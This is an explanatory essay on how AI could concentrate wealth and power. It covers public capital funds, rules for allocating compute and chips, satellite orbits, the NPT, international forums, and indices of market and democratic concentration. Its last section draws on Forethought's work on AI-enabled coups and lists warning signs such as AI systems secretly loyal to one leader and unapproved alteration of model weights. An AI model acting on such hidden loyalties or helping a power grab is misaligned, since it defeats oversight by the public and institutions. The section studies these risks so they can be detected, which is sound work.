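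In the earlier example, suppose a public fund provided basic capital by buying an equal part of everyone's capital until it held about 22% of the total, and paid the income out equally. This would keep the top tenth's share at 53.5% even with a labour share of 20%. A 22% tax on capital income, also paid out equally, would have the same effect in the first year.

The fund and the tax could then diverge. The fund's income would grow with the capital it owned, while under the tax the old owners would keep their capital and have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for lower payments. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of elites predicts the same kind of pressure. However, a government could raid the fund or use its shareholder votes to control companies.

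Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell their shares. When Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a few buyers ended up with valuable companies. Alaska, by contrast, has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. Residents can't sell their claim on the fund.

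None of this helps much in a country whose people own few chips or robots. The country can tax only what is within its reach, and AI income that goes abroad makes the whole country poorer. Growiec and colleagues point out that measured inequality at home could even fall, because the richest owners would live elsewhere.

### Wages and jobs so far

Growiec and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call the economic effects of AI "disappointing" outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They also cite research that found workers' share of income was lower in European regions where AI had developed further. Both can be true, since AI could shift income from workers to owners without adding much to total income.

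In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that AI chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. In another 2025 study, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022, while pay had changed much less.

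The American result fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would start by hiring fewer graduates, though other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic, are hard to rule out completely. Neither study covers 2026. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year, so results from 2025, including the studies behind the word "disappointing", are weak evidence of the latest models' effects.

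Average pay can also be misleading. Suppose a company employs five junior staff at $50,000 and five senior staff at $100,000, then replaces all the juniors with AI. Average pay rises from $75,000 to $100,000, even though total pay falls by a third.

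## Which default rules favour those already ahead?

Maresca's model assumes that households will receive AI workers according to their wealth. Governments and international bodies often divide new rights in a similar way, according to what each party already has. Such a rule can formally treat everyone alike and still preserve their original ranking.

| Rule | Who gains most | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
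| Grandfathering (new rights follow present holdings or use) | The largest holders | People keep what they have built up |
| First come, first served | Whoever can act soonest | Nothing useful sits idle |
| Sale to the highest bidder | Whoever has the most money | The resource goes to its most profitable use |
| Votes weighted by contribution | The largest payers | Those who pay should control the money |
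| Membership by present capability | Whoever is capable when the list closes | An agreement needs the parties who can act |
| Inaction | Whoever is in control now | Nobody has to agree on anything |

Some of these rules also let those they favour block changes to them. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where votes roughly follow members' financial contributions. The most important decisions, including changes to the contributions that determine the votes, need 85%, so the United States can block them alone.

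### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose countries A, B and C hold 70, 25 and 5 units of compute, and 100 new units become available. The table shows each country's total afterwards under three ways of dividing the new units.

| | Share of population | Compute before | New units by present holdings | New units by population | New units equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70 | 140 | 100 | 103.3 |
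| B | 30% | 25 | 50 | 55 | 58.3 |
| C | 40% | 5 | 10 | 45 | 38.3 |

Dividing the new units in proportion to current holdings doubles everyone's compute, so C grows at the same rate as A. But A's lead over C also doubles, from 65 units to 130.

A starts with almost 19 times as much compute per person as C, and grandfathering leaves that ratio unchanged. Dividing the new units by population cuts the ratio to about 3, and dividing them equally cuts it to about 3.6. A still has the most compute in every column. Even if all 100 new units went to B and C, split so that both ended up with the same compute per person, A would have about a quarter more per person than either.

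Under first come, first served, A might take all 100 units because it already had the buildings and electricity. A sale would divide the units the same way as grandfathering if each country's budget were proportional to its present compute, but the countries would have to pay. Suppose each unit costs $1 billion and the seller shares the $100 billion among the three countries by population. A pays $70 billion and gets $30 billion back, while C pays $5 billion and gets $40 billion back. Under grandfathering, C would get the same 5 units but no money.

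C might lack the electricity to run 40 new units, which is a reasonable objection to dividing them by population. But if C owned the units, it could rent them to A.

### Satellite orbits

A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears fixed from the ground. Satellites close together in this *geostationary orbit* interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies, so space is limited. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, registers positions and frequencies. Under its original rule, whoever registered first had priority, and later users had to avoid interfering with them. The ITU describes "first come, first served" as a way to use the orbit efficiently and cheaply.

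Countries that could not yet afford satellites feared that the good positions in geostationary orbit would be gone by the time they could. In late 1976, seven countries on the equator, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá, with Brazil as an observer, according to *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* in the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy. In the declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries (1976), they claimed the parts of the orbit above their land as national territory. They said that anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there would need permission from the country below, and that satellites already there had no right to stay.

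The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating outer space. The equatorial countries replied that the treaty didn't define outer space, and that the geostationary orbit was not part of outer space because it existed only through the Earth's gravity. They added that the industrial countries had used the ban as cover for a "technological partition of the orbit".

The United States and several other countries rejected the claim to territory. The claim was weak, since the Earth's gravity also holds the Moon in orbit. Accepting it would also have created a new privilege, because a poor country far from the equator, such as Nepal, would have gained nothing.

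The complaint about access was more successful. In 1988 an ITU conference gave every member state a national allotment, a reserved right to use certain frequencies from the orbit. The rules aim to guarantee equitable access "in practice". A latecomer can therefore still find a place, but only in parts of two frequency ranges, and it has to pay for a satellite. Most other frequencies remained first come, first served.

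That rule doesn't always favour the rich. Around 1990 Tonga, with about 100,000 people and no satellites, registered claims to 16 orbital positions. It ended up with six, which it could rent to foreign companies. Registering a claim cost far less than building a satellite, so a small country that moved quickly could claim positions before larger ones did.

African regulators are now making the same argument about newer frequencies. They worry that first come, first served will again limit what is left for developing countries. The African Telecommunications Union asked the ITU to study equitable access to these frequencies, according to *Brief of AI 1.6* (2026), where "AI" stands for "agenda item". The brief comes from the Uganda Communications Commission, and Uganda signed the Bogotá declaration in 1976.

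### The nuclear cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China had tested its first device little more than two years before the cutoff. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects their right to civil nuclear energy and commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

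India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it legitimised nuclear weapons for five countries and banned them for everyone else. India tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. During the negotiations, West Germany and Italy objected to binding themselves permanently, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which its members would decide how long to extend it.

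When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, those without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to demand faster disarmament. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967, and that cut-off date has never moved. Any amendment needs the consent of all five, so each can block a change to the date that benefits them. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, but in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with its civil nuclear industry.

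In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty probably helped limit the spread by letting neighbours check on one another, though American protection and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back.

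The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done less to make the five recognised nuclear states disarm. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended, but all five states still have them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The 1967 cutoff preserved a privilege, but it may also have made countries without the bomb safer than they would have been in a world with 25 nuclear powers.

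### Free emission permits

The European Union's emissions trading system began in 2005. Power stations and factories must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade these permits. At first, governments gave away nearly all the permits, mostly according to past emissions, so the largest polluters received the most.

Suppose a coal power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a permit to emit one tonne sells for €20. The owner received the permits free but gives up €20 by using one instead of selling it, so the station will run only if the price of electricity covers the €20 as well as the coal. If coal stations set the market price, customers pay €20 more per megawatt-hour and the owner keeps the money.

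Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60% to 100% of the price of the permits. In a study for the environmental group WWF, the consultancy Point Carbon expected windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion in five countries between 2008 and 2012. Owners of nuclear and hydroelectric stations gained too, because they sold at the higher price and needed no permits.

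Environmental groups and factories with large electricity bills objected. Germany's competition authority accused the power company RWE of overcharging industrial customers for permits it had received free. Since 2013, power companies in most member states have had to buy their permits at auction. Many factories still get free permits because governments fear the factories would otherwise move abroad, but the number each one gets now depends on how much an efficient plant would emit.

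Companies that received free permits still had a reason to pollute less, because they could sell a spare permit for each tonne of emissions they avoided. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the system had prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016. Giving permits away also made industry more willing to accept the system.

The EU's carbon permits and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both initially favoured those already ahead. The EU later withdrew much of this advantage from power companies, which could lobby against the change but had no vote on it. By contrast, each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto amendments to the treaty.

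### Who may buy AI chips?

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists no limit for 18 close allies and partners. Most other countries could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their governments signed a security agreement. Small orders would not have counted towards these limits, and approved companies could have imported more.

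None of the 18 countries on the list was in Africa or Latin America. The list also left out some military allies, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would resent this "bitterly". The standard cap was the same for each country it covered. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that India and the Solomon Islands would have had the same allowance. That is one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 16 in the Solomon Islands.

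Another part of the rule was closer to grandfathering. Trusted companies based in the United States and the 18 favoured places could put up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in other countries, so a company with 2 million chips could send 140,000 abroad and one with 20,000 could send 1,400. Those chips would not count against the host country's cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. An American cloud company could therefore have kept building in a country whose own companies had reached the limit.

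The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and for a time it relied partly on individual deals. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that licences for the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a draft that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere. Under the draft, countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more might have had to make similar investments or provide security guarantees, according to EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

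Terms like these come close to a sale to the highest bidder. A country would need $2 billion to build $1 billion of AI infrastructure at home, because the other $1 billion would go into an investment in the United States. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would double the price of the chips for a foreign buyer, which overstates the cost because the American investment may earn a profit.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company don't need one, though the exporter must report the sale. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre therefore has to wait for a licence that its American-owned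 competitors in Malaysia don't need.

The government's security reason for the rule is that it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Days before the rule, news reports alleged that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce was prepared for the rule and promised closer checks on data centres, while Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. American authorities can punish American companies for breaking the rules more easily than foreign ones, but the exemption still helps the American cloud companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

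### Hosting data centres without controlling them

No international rule decides where data centres go, so companies build them where they find electricity, customers and money, mostly in the United States. A country that attracts a data centre gains some tax and jobs, and could in theory cut off its electricity. But American law can still restrict how the data centre uses American chips. Under the November rule, a data centre anywhere needs a licence if it uses these chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster gives a threshold equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

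China is drafting export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry proposed in October to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The ministry's stated reasons include preventing misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself.

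Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology that is already public would stay outside the controls. A Kenyan hospital could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot. But if a new model contained restricted technology, running it on Kenyan computers could require Beijing's permission. Even with simplified licensing for open-source exports, some technology that can now leave China unless officials intervene would need their approval first.

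### Seats in international forums

Many early talks on AI took place in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, counts only four of the OECD's 38 members as part of the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The four are Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica. The summits have been more open. Britain invited China, Kenya and Nigeria, among others, and India hosted the summit of February 2026. But each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

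The United Nations offers much wider membership. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach". Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, wanted rules that guarantee those countries a fair part.

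The United Nations says the panel's members reflect gender, geography and different levels of technological development. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two nominees from the United States and one each from Uganda, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Seats on the panel are divided much more equally than chips are. But poorer countries have the most seats in the bodies with the least power. The panel only writes reports, which it presents to the Global Dialogue, and neither body can tell an AI company or a government what to do.

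Technical standards partly favour those already ahead. They describe, for example, how a company should test an AI system or manage its risks. At ISO, the main international standards body, each country that takes part in a committee has one vote. But the people who write the drafts have more influence than those who vote on them, and writing takes time. If each committee required half a year of an engineer's time, at a cost of $60,000, and two trips abroad at $5,000 each, taking part in ten committees would cost $700,000 a year. That would be a negligible expense for Google, but 70% of a $1 million budget at a small country's standards office.

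Under World Trade Organization rules, members should generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A government that couldn't afford to help write a standard may therefore have to justify departing from it.

### The postcolonial reading

Postcolonial scholars see these patterns as continuing a colonial order. In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025) draw on Third World Approaches to International Law, a tradition whose proponents hold that international law helps maintain global hierarchies while appearing neutral. They compare African countries that adopt European or OECD rules on AI to colonies that received their legal codes from Europe. They also argue that AI companies take data from Africa as colonial companies took raw materials, and that AI companies pay workers in Kenya little to review traumatic content.

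The most specific argument concerns investment treaties, which many African governments have signed and which let foreign companies challenge laws that reduce their profits. This can make a government hesitate to pass a data-protection law. The comparison with colonial codes is overstated, because a colony could not refuse its code, while Kenya can decline to copy the EU's AI law, even if Kenyan companies that sell in Europe have to follow it. Nigeria already requires companies to store certain data inside the country.

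More seats would not necessarily satisfy these critics. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries join a forum while others still control its money, agenda and decisions. The same could happen with the UN panel. Png also warns against treating the Global South as one bloc or as a passive victim. Poor countries have often shaped international rules, and China is now a powerful supplier of technology and standards to the rest of the South.

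The equatorial countries had made a similar complaint in Bogotá, saying that industrial powers had skilfully drafted space law for their own benefit when developing countries lacked scientific advice. The complaint suggested a practical remedy, which the reserved allotments of 1988 partly provided.

### The case for small forums

Small groups can act faster than large ones, and AI is advancing so quickly that a year's delay matters. The G7 began its Hiroshima Process on AI in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for AI companies by the end of October. UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create their scientific panel on AI, but took another 17 months to appoint its members.

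Capability is also a good reason for membership, since the United States can send inspectors to OpenAI's data centres and Saint Kitts and Nevis can't. Adan accepts that an agreement among the few countries with leading AI companies could remove much of the risk, and that their rules may spread. A plan for a minimum corporate tax, for example, started in the OECD and G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries.

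Adan still thinks policymakers underrate inclusion. AI abilities spread, so countries that matter little today may matter later. One country that lets people publish dangerous biological design tools could undermine every other country's precautions. Countries left out of the first talks may also distrust the result. Adan blames exclusion for the failure of two earlier treaty efforts led by rich countries, one on investment and the other on counterfeit goods.

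Countries can also take on more responsibility without getting extra votes, as rich countries do under climate treaties. Granting privileges together with duties can go wrong, as it did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave five powers their special status at once but let them put off disarmament.

A small forum is easiest to defend when it makes the first rules for the most capable AI companies and admits other countries as they qualify. For example, it could offer a seat to any country with 1% of the world's AI compute. A similar rule for nuclear weapons would have been disastrous because it would have rewarded countries for building them. A compute threshold might encourage some countries to buy chips just to get a seat, but that is a much smaller danger.

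### History or present capacity?

A country with few chips and engineers would have little influence over AI whatever its past. Researchers could test whether colonial history has a separate effect by comparing countries that have similar incomes, compute and numbers of AI researchers today but different colonial histories. If former colonies still had fewer seats, or won fewer changes to draft rules, lack of capacity could not fully explain the difference.

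The American chip rules give little support to the idea that colonial history explains which countries are favoured. The favoured list of 2025 included Ireland, South Korea and Taiwan, which foreign powers once ruled, but not Portugal, which had an empire for five centuries. In 2026 Thailand, which Europeans never colonised, came under the same licence requirement as its formerly colonised neighbours. Alliances and the risk of smuggling explain these choices better. Present capacity can't explain, however, why the G7 includes Italy and Canada but not India, which has a larger economy. The group's membership has hardly changed since the 1970s, which is evidence of historical continuity, though not necessarily colonial continuity.

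Comparing countries with equal capacity can also hide an effect of history. Suppose colonial rule left a country with poor schools, so it now has few engineers and no seat on a standards committee. A comparison with other countries that have few engineers would find no effect of colonial rule, even though colonial rule caused the shortage. Studying whether colonial rule had such an effect requires evidence like Dell's on forced labour in Peru, which is subject to the doubts that Conley and Kelly raised.

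A standards body could test the rest of the chain by holding a lottery for grants that pay engineers from poorer countries to attend its meetings for several years. Researchers would count how many of the winners' proposals reached the final text. If the winners soon did as well as equally experienced engineers from rich countries, cost was the main barrier. If they attended every meeting and the committee still rarely adopted their proposals, Png's paradox would be the better explanation, and the committee would need to change how it sets its agenda and chooses its drafters.

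## Which warning signs have been proposed, and what do they measure?

A lottery for standards grants would take several years to produce a result, and control over AI could change a great deal in that time. People who want to act sooner need *warning signs*, which are observable measures or events that suggest power is more likely to become concentrated later. Examples could be a company's growing market share or a government's dismissal of an auditor.

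Researchers and officials have looked for warning signs in markets, in relations between groups, in the condition of democracy, and inside AI projects and governments. Some of the signs they propose are *composite indices*, which scale, weight and combine many measures into a single score.

| Measure | What it observes | Who produces it | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Companies' shares of a market | Competition authorities | Case by case, mostly for mergers | In use |
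| Estimates of compute ownership and the open-weight lag | Who owns AI chips, and how far open models trail closed ones | Epoch AI and others | Several times a year | In use |
| AI Power Disparity Index | The power of one group over another | Nobody yet | Undecided | Proposed in 2025 |
| Liberal Democracy Index | Elections, freedoms and checks on the executive | A research project at the University of Gothenburg | Yearly | In use |
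| Index of vulnerability to AI-amplified backsliding | Conditions in a country that AI could make worse | A team of four researchers | Once so far | Pilot, 2026 |
| Signs inside AI projects and governments | Loyalty, access, suppliers and audits | Nobody regularly | No schedule | Partly proposed, partly inferred |

### Shares of a market

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%,

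40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A market with four equal companies would score 2,500. The example scores higher because squaring gives large shares extra weight. Its biggest company sells four times as much as the smallest but adds 16 times as many points. A market with only one company scores 10,000, and a market with many small companies scores close to zero.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 points on the index and highly concentrated above that. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, they currently presume that a merger will substantially lessen competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut this presumption.

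If the two smallest companies in the example merged, their combined 30% share would add 900 points to the index, compared with 500 from their separate shares. The index would rise by 400 to 3,400, putting the merger well over the threshold. A merger between two companies with 7% each would add only 98 points.

These guidelines date from 2023, under President Biden. According to The Global Legal Post, the second Trump administration decided to keep using them. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still describes them.

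The index gives very different results for different layers of the AI supply chain. In Voronoi's figures for chip supply, Nvidia's 65.5% and Google's 22% alone contribute almost 4,800 points. Ownership of AI compute looks much less concentrated. If Google has 25%, the next four American companies split 46% equally and all other owners are small, the index is a little under 1,200. The figure for compute that outsiders can rent could be quite different, because the owners keep much of their compute for themselves.

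A high score also doesn't show that a company is in charge. ASML's market has the maximum score of 10,000, but governments decide whether ASML may sell to China.

Because authorities mostly calculate the index when companies want to merge, it can miss slower changes. Nvidia became dominant mainly by selling more chips, which doesn't set off a merger review. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips track gradual change better, as do the estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If that lag grew from three months to a year while the largest owners' share of compute kept rising, a few companies would probably be gaining control of the models as well as the hardware.

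### Power over other groups

The AI Power Disparity Index, which five researchers proposed in September 2025, is meant to measure power that market share doesn't capture, such as a company's power over a university or a ministry. It would describe the relation between two groups by Dahl's bases, means, scope and amount (called "degree" in the index), plus the costs to each side.

Suppose an AI company wants a university laboratory to study a topic that the company cares about.

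| Part of the relation | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company can draw on | Chips and money |
| Means | How the company uses them | It offers the laboratory free computing time |
| Scope | Which of the laboratory's actions it can affect | The choice of research topics |
| Degree | How much it changes the chance of an action | The chance of studying the topic rises from 20% to 60%, a degree of 0.4 |
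| Cost to the company | What the attempt costs | Little, if the chips would otherwise be idle |
| Cost to the laboratory | What its response costs | A great deal to refuse, if it can't afford chips elsewhere |

The designers haven't settled how to define the last part. They describe it once as what someone loses by complying and once as what they lose by refusing, and the two can be very different. In the example, the laboratory loses little by complying and a lot by refusing, and the company's power comes from that difference.

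The first version would cover four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, so there are 12 relations to describe. For instance, universities train researchers whom companies hire, and companies fund university research. Civil society includes the general public as well as organisations that can audit AI systems or sue their developers. Governments can pass laws and also influence companies through what they buy.

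The designers want to publish a profile of each group, a set of numbers for each relation, and a written report. They are wary of reducing a group's power to a single total, for much the same reason that Dahl declined to compare the professor with the police. They also don't want every difference in power to disappear, since a government should have more power to regulate than a company does.

Four groups are too few to show some of the most important changes. If one AI company bought all its rivals, the technology sector's power over universities might hardly change. If a president took over powers that belong to Congress, the index would not change, because it counts both as government. The designers accept that their groups are not uniform and suggest that the final version could divide the technology sector into, say, ten parts. It would also have to divide government to detect a concentration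 of power within the state.

Experts would choose the groups, indicators and data through a *Delphi process*. They answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity is especially useful for this subject because the participants have power over one another. A campaigner might hesitate to contradict a famous professor in a meeting, and the professor might hesitate to contradict a company that funds research.

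The first round would be an open discussion of whether the index is a good idea. The organisers would start with people they know, ask them to suggest others, and then recruit whoever was missing. If the first group contained many people from large companies, for example, they would look for more from small ones.

The proposed index has no scores yet, and nobody has agreed to produce them, though its designers would like an established project such as Stanford's AI Index to do so. Judging from recent trends, they believe technology companies are gaining power over the other three groups, and they cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also strengthen universities and civil society, so the proposed index would have to measure both effects.

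Some kinds of power will be hard to count. The designers mention press releases as a possible measure of how actively a group tries to influence the political agenda. But the agenda-setting that Bachrach and Baratz described often means keeping an issue quiet, and a company that succeeds at this has no reason to publish a press release about it.

### Checks on the executive

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) has long measured power within the state. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts have contributed to its data, which cover over 600 attributes of political life in 202 countries and territories, some as far back as 1789. An expert might judge, for example, how likely a legislature is to investigate a government that breaks the law. Experts answer most questions on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model then combines their answers and estimates how uncertain the result is.

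The project's best-known measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1. One part covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, such as a free press. The other covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and how well courts and the legislature can restrain the executive.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The largest change of the year was in the United States, whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, moving it from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. A fall of that size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India under Narendra Modi.

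The measure of how well Congress restrains the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century. The equivalent measure for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Experts' rating of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025 on the 0-to-4 scale. Nord and colleagues also describe events that fit these scores. President Trump dismissed inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters.

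V-Dem scores the quality of elections only in election years, so the American figures for 2025 reuse the scores from the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. This kept the overall score from falling further. The next edition will be the first in which the November 2026 midterm elections can affect it.

In a commentary published with the V-Dem report, four of the project's five principal investigators defend the data but consider some of the conclusions overstated. They point out that 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025, and that the average country's score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372. But they call the American decline "the big story" of the year and agree that it is the largest in the country's history. The finding about the United States is therefore better supported than the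 one about a worldwide collapse.

V-Dem also keeps a watchlist, which is closer to a warning than the yearly scores are. The watchlist uses a narrower index of electoral democracy. V-Dem normally counts a country as autocratising once its score on this index has fallen by 0.1, and the watchlist includes countries whose scores have fallen by at least 0.075 but not yet by enough to count. The 2026 list has eight of these countries, including Portugal, Bulgaria and Vanuatu. Three others, including South Korea, are close to qualifying as democratising.

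These scores are relevant because most proposals for controlling AI depend on a legislature that asks questions and a government that obeys the courts. A president who wanted to replace officials with obedient AI systems would meet less resistance from a Congress that scores 0.61 than from one that scores 0.86. However, none of the scores measures AI, and the decline in the American scores isn't evidence that AI caused it.

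### A pilot index for AI and backsliding

In 2026 four researchers tried to measure the connection with AI more directly. Their pilot index scores 27 countries on how vulnerable they are to *democratic backsliding*, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks by an elected government, when AI makes it worse. They look at five "drivers":

- **Economic inequality:** AI takes over jobs, and governments come to depend on AI revenue instead of income tax.
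- **The information environment:** AI produces convincing fakes and propaganda aimed at particular people.
- **Elite defection:** AI brings a few people enormous wealth and upsets the existing balance among elites.
- **State capacity:** AI develops faster than governments can regulate it.
- **Polarisation:** algorithms spread outrage and separate people with different views.

The index uses 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of a democracy. The researchers put them on a common scale by comparing each country with the highest and lowest values among the 27. Suppose one indicator were the top tenth's share of income, which ranged from 25% to 60%. A country where it was 32% would score

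100 × (60 − 32) / (60 − 25) = 80

The researchers combine the indicators into a score for each driver and average the five scores. A higher score means only that a country is less vulnerable than lower-scoring countries. It is not a probability that democracy will survive.

Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6. All of the top ten were liberal democracies, but this is less informative because three-quarters of the indicators measure the health of democracy itself. The researchers included them so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with equally capable AI, reasoning that even modest AI is dangerous where power is already concentrated. That may be right, but the ranking can't be evidence for it because the ranking is built on that assumption.

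Polarisation was the lowest-scoring driver for every country in the top two-thirds of the ranking, but for hardly any in the bottom third. Countries differed less on polarisation than on any other driver, with a range of about 32 points compared with about 60 for the others, so polarisation stands out as a weakness mainly in countries that do well on everything else. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that Denmark, for example, is more polarised than China. Countries that mix democratic and authoritarian features tended to do worst on economic inequality and state capacity.

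The pilot leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch. Its state capacity driver covers governments too weak to regulate AI companies, but not governments that AI makes too strong. The researchers want to add executive use of AI, although they expect it to be hard to measure because so much depends on how a government sets up its systems. They also plan to cover more countries and consider ways AI could help democracy, such as better fact-checking.

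### Signs inside AI projects and governments

Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups focuses on what the pilot leaves out. Its three risk factors are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Tom Davidson has also discussed warning indicators on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. But the written work mostly describes dangers and safeguards rather than signs an outsider could observe.

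The table lists ten possible signs. "Stated" means Forethought describes the condition itself as a danger or proposes a way to detect it. "Inferred" means the sign follows from one of the risk factors or safeguards, but Forethought does not suggest monitoring it.

| Sign | Where it might show up | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer companies can build frontier models | Test results, mergers | Stated |
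| A government merges frontier AI development into one project | Laws, budgets | Stated |
| The military depends on one AI supplier | Purchasing records | Stated |
| Someone asks an AI system to help with a coup | Automatic alerts to independent parties | Stated |
| Somebody alters a finished model without approval | Digital fingerprints of its weights | Stated |
| AI systems that answer to one person replace officials | Staff numbers, contracts, the systems' instructions | Inferred |
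| Only a few leaders can use the best model, or nobody records how they use it | Access lists, logs | Inferred |
| A company or government removes auditors or restricts what they see | Contracts, auditors' public statements | Inferred |
| A few executives take a growing part of a company's compute for their own projects | Internal records of compute use | Inferred |
| Officials skip safety checks because of an emergency | Waivers, emergency orders | Inferred |

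The number of leading companies is the easiest of these to follow. Forethought notes that by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had held first place on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Anyone can look up such results, but they don't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

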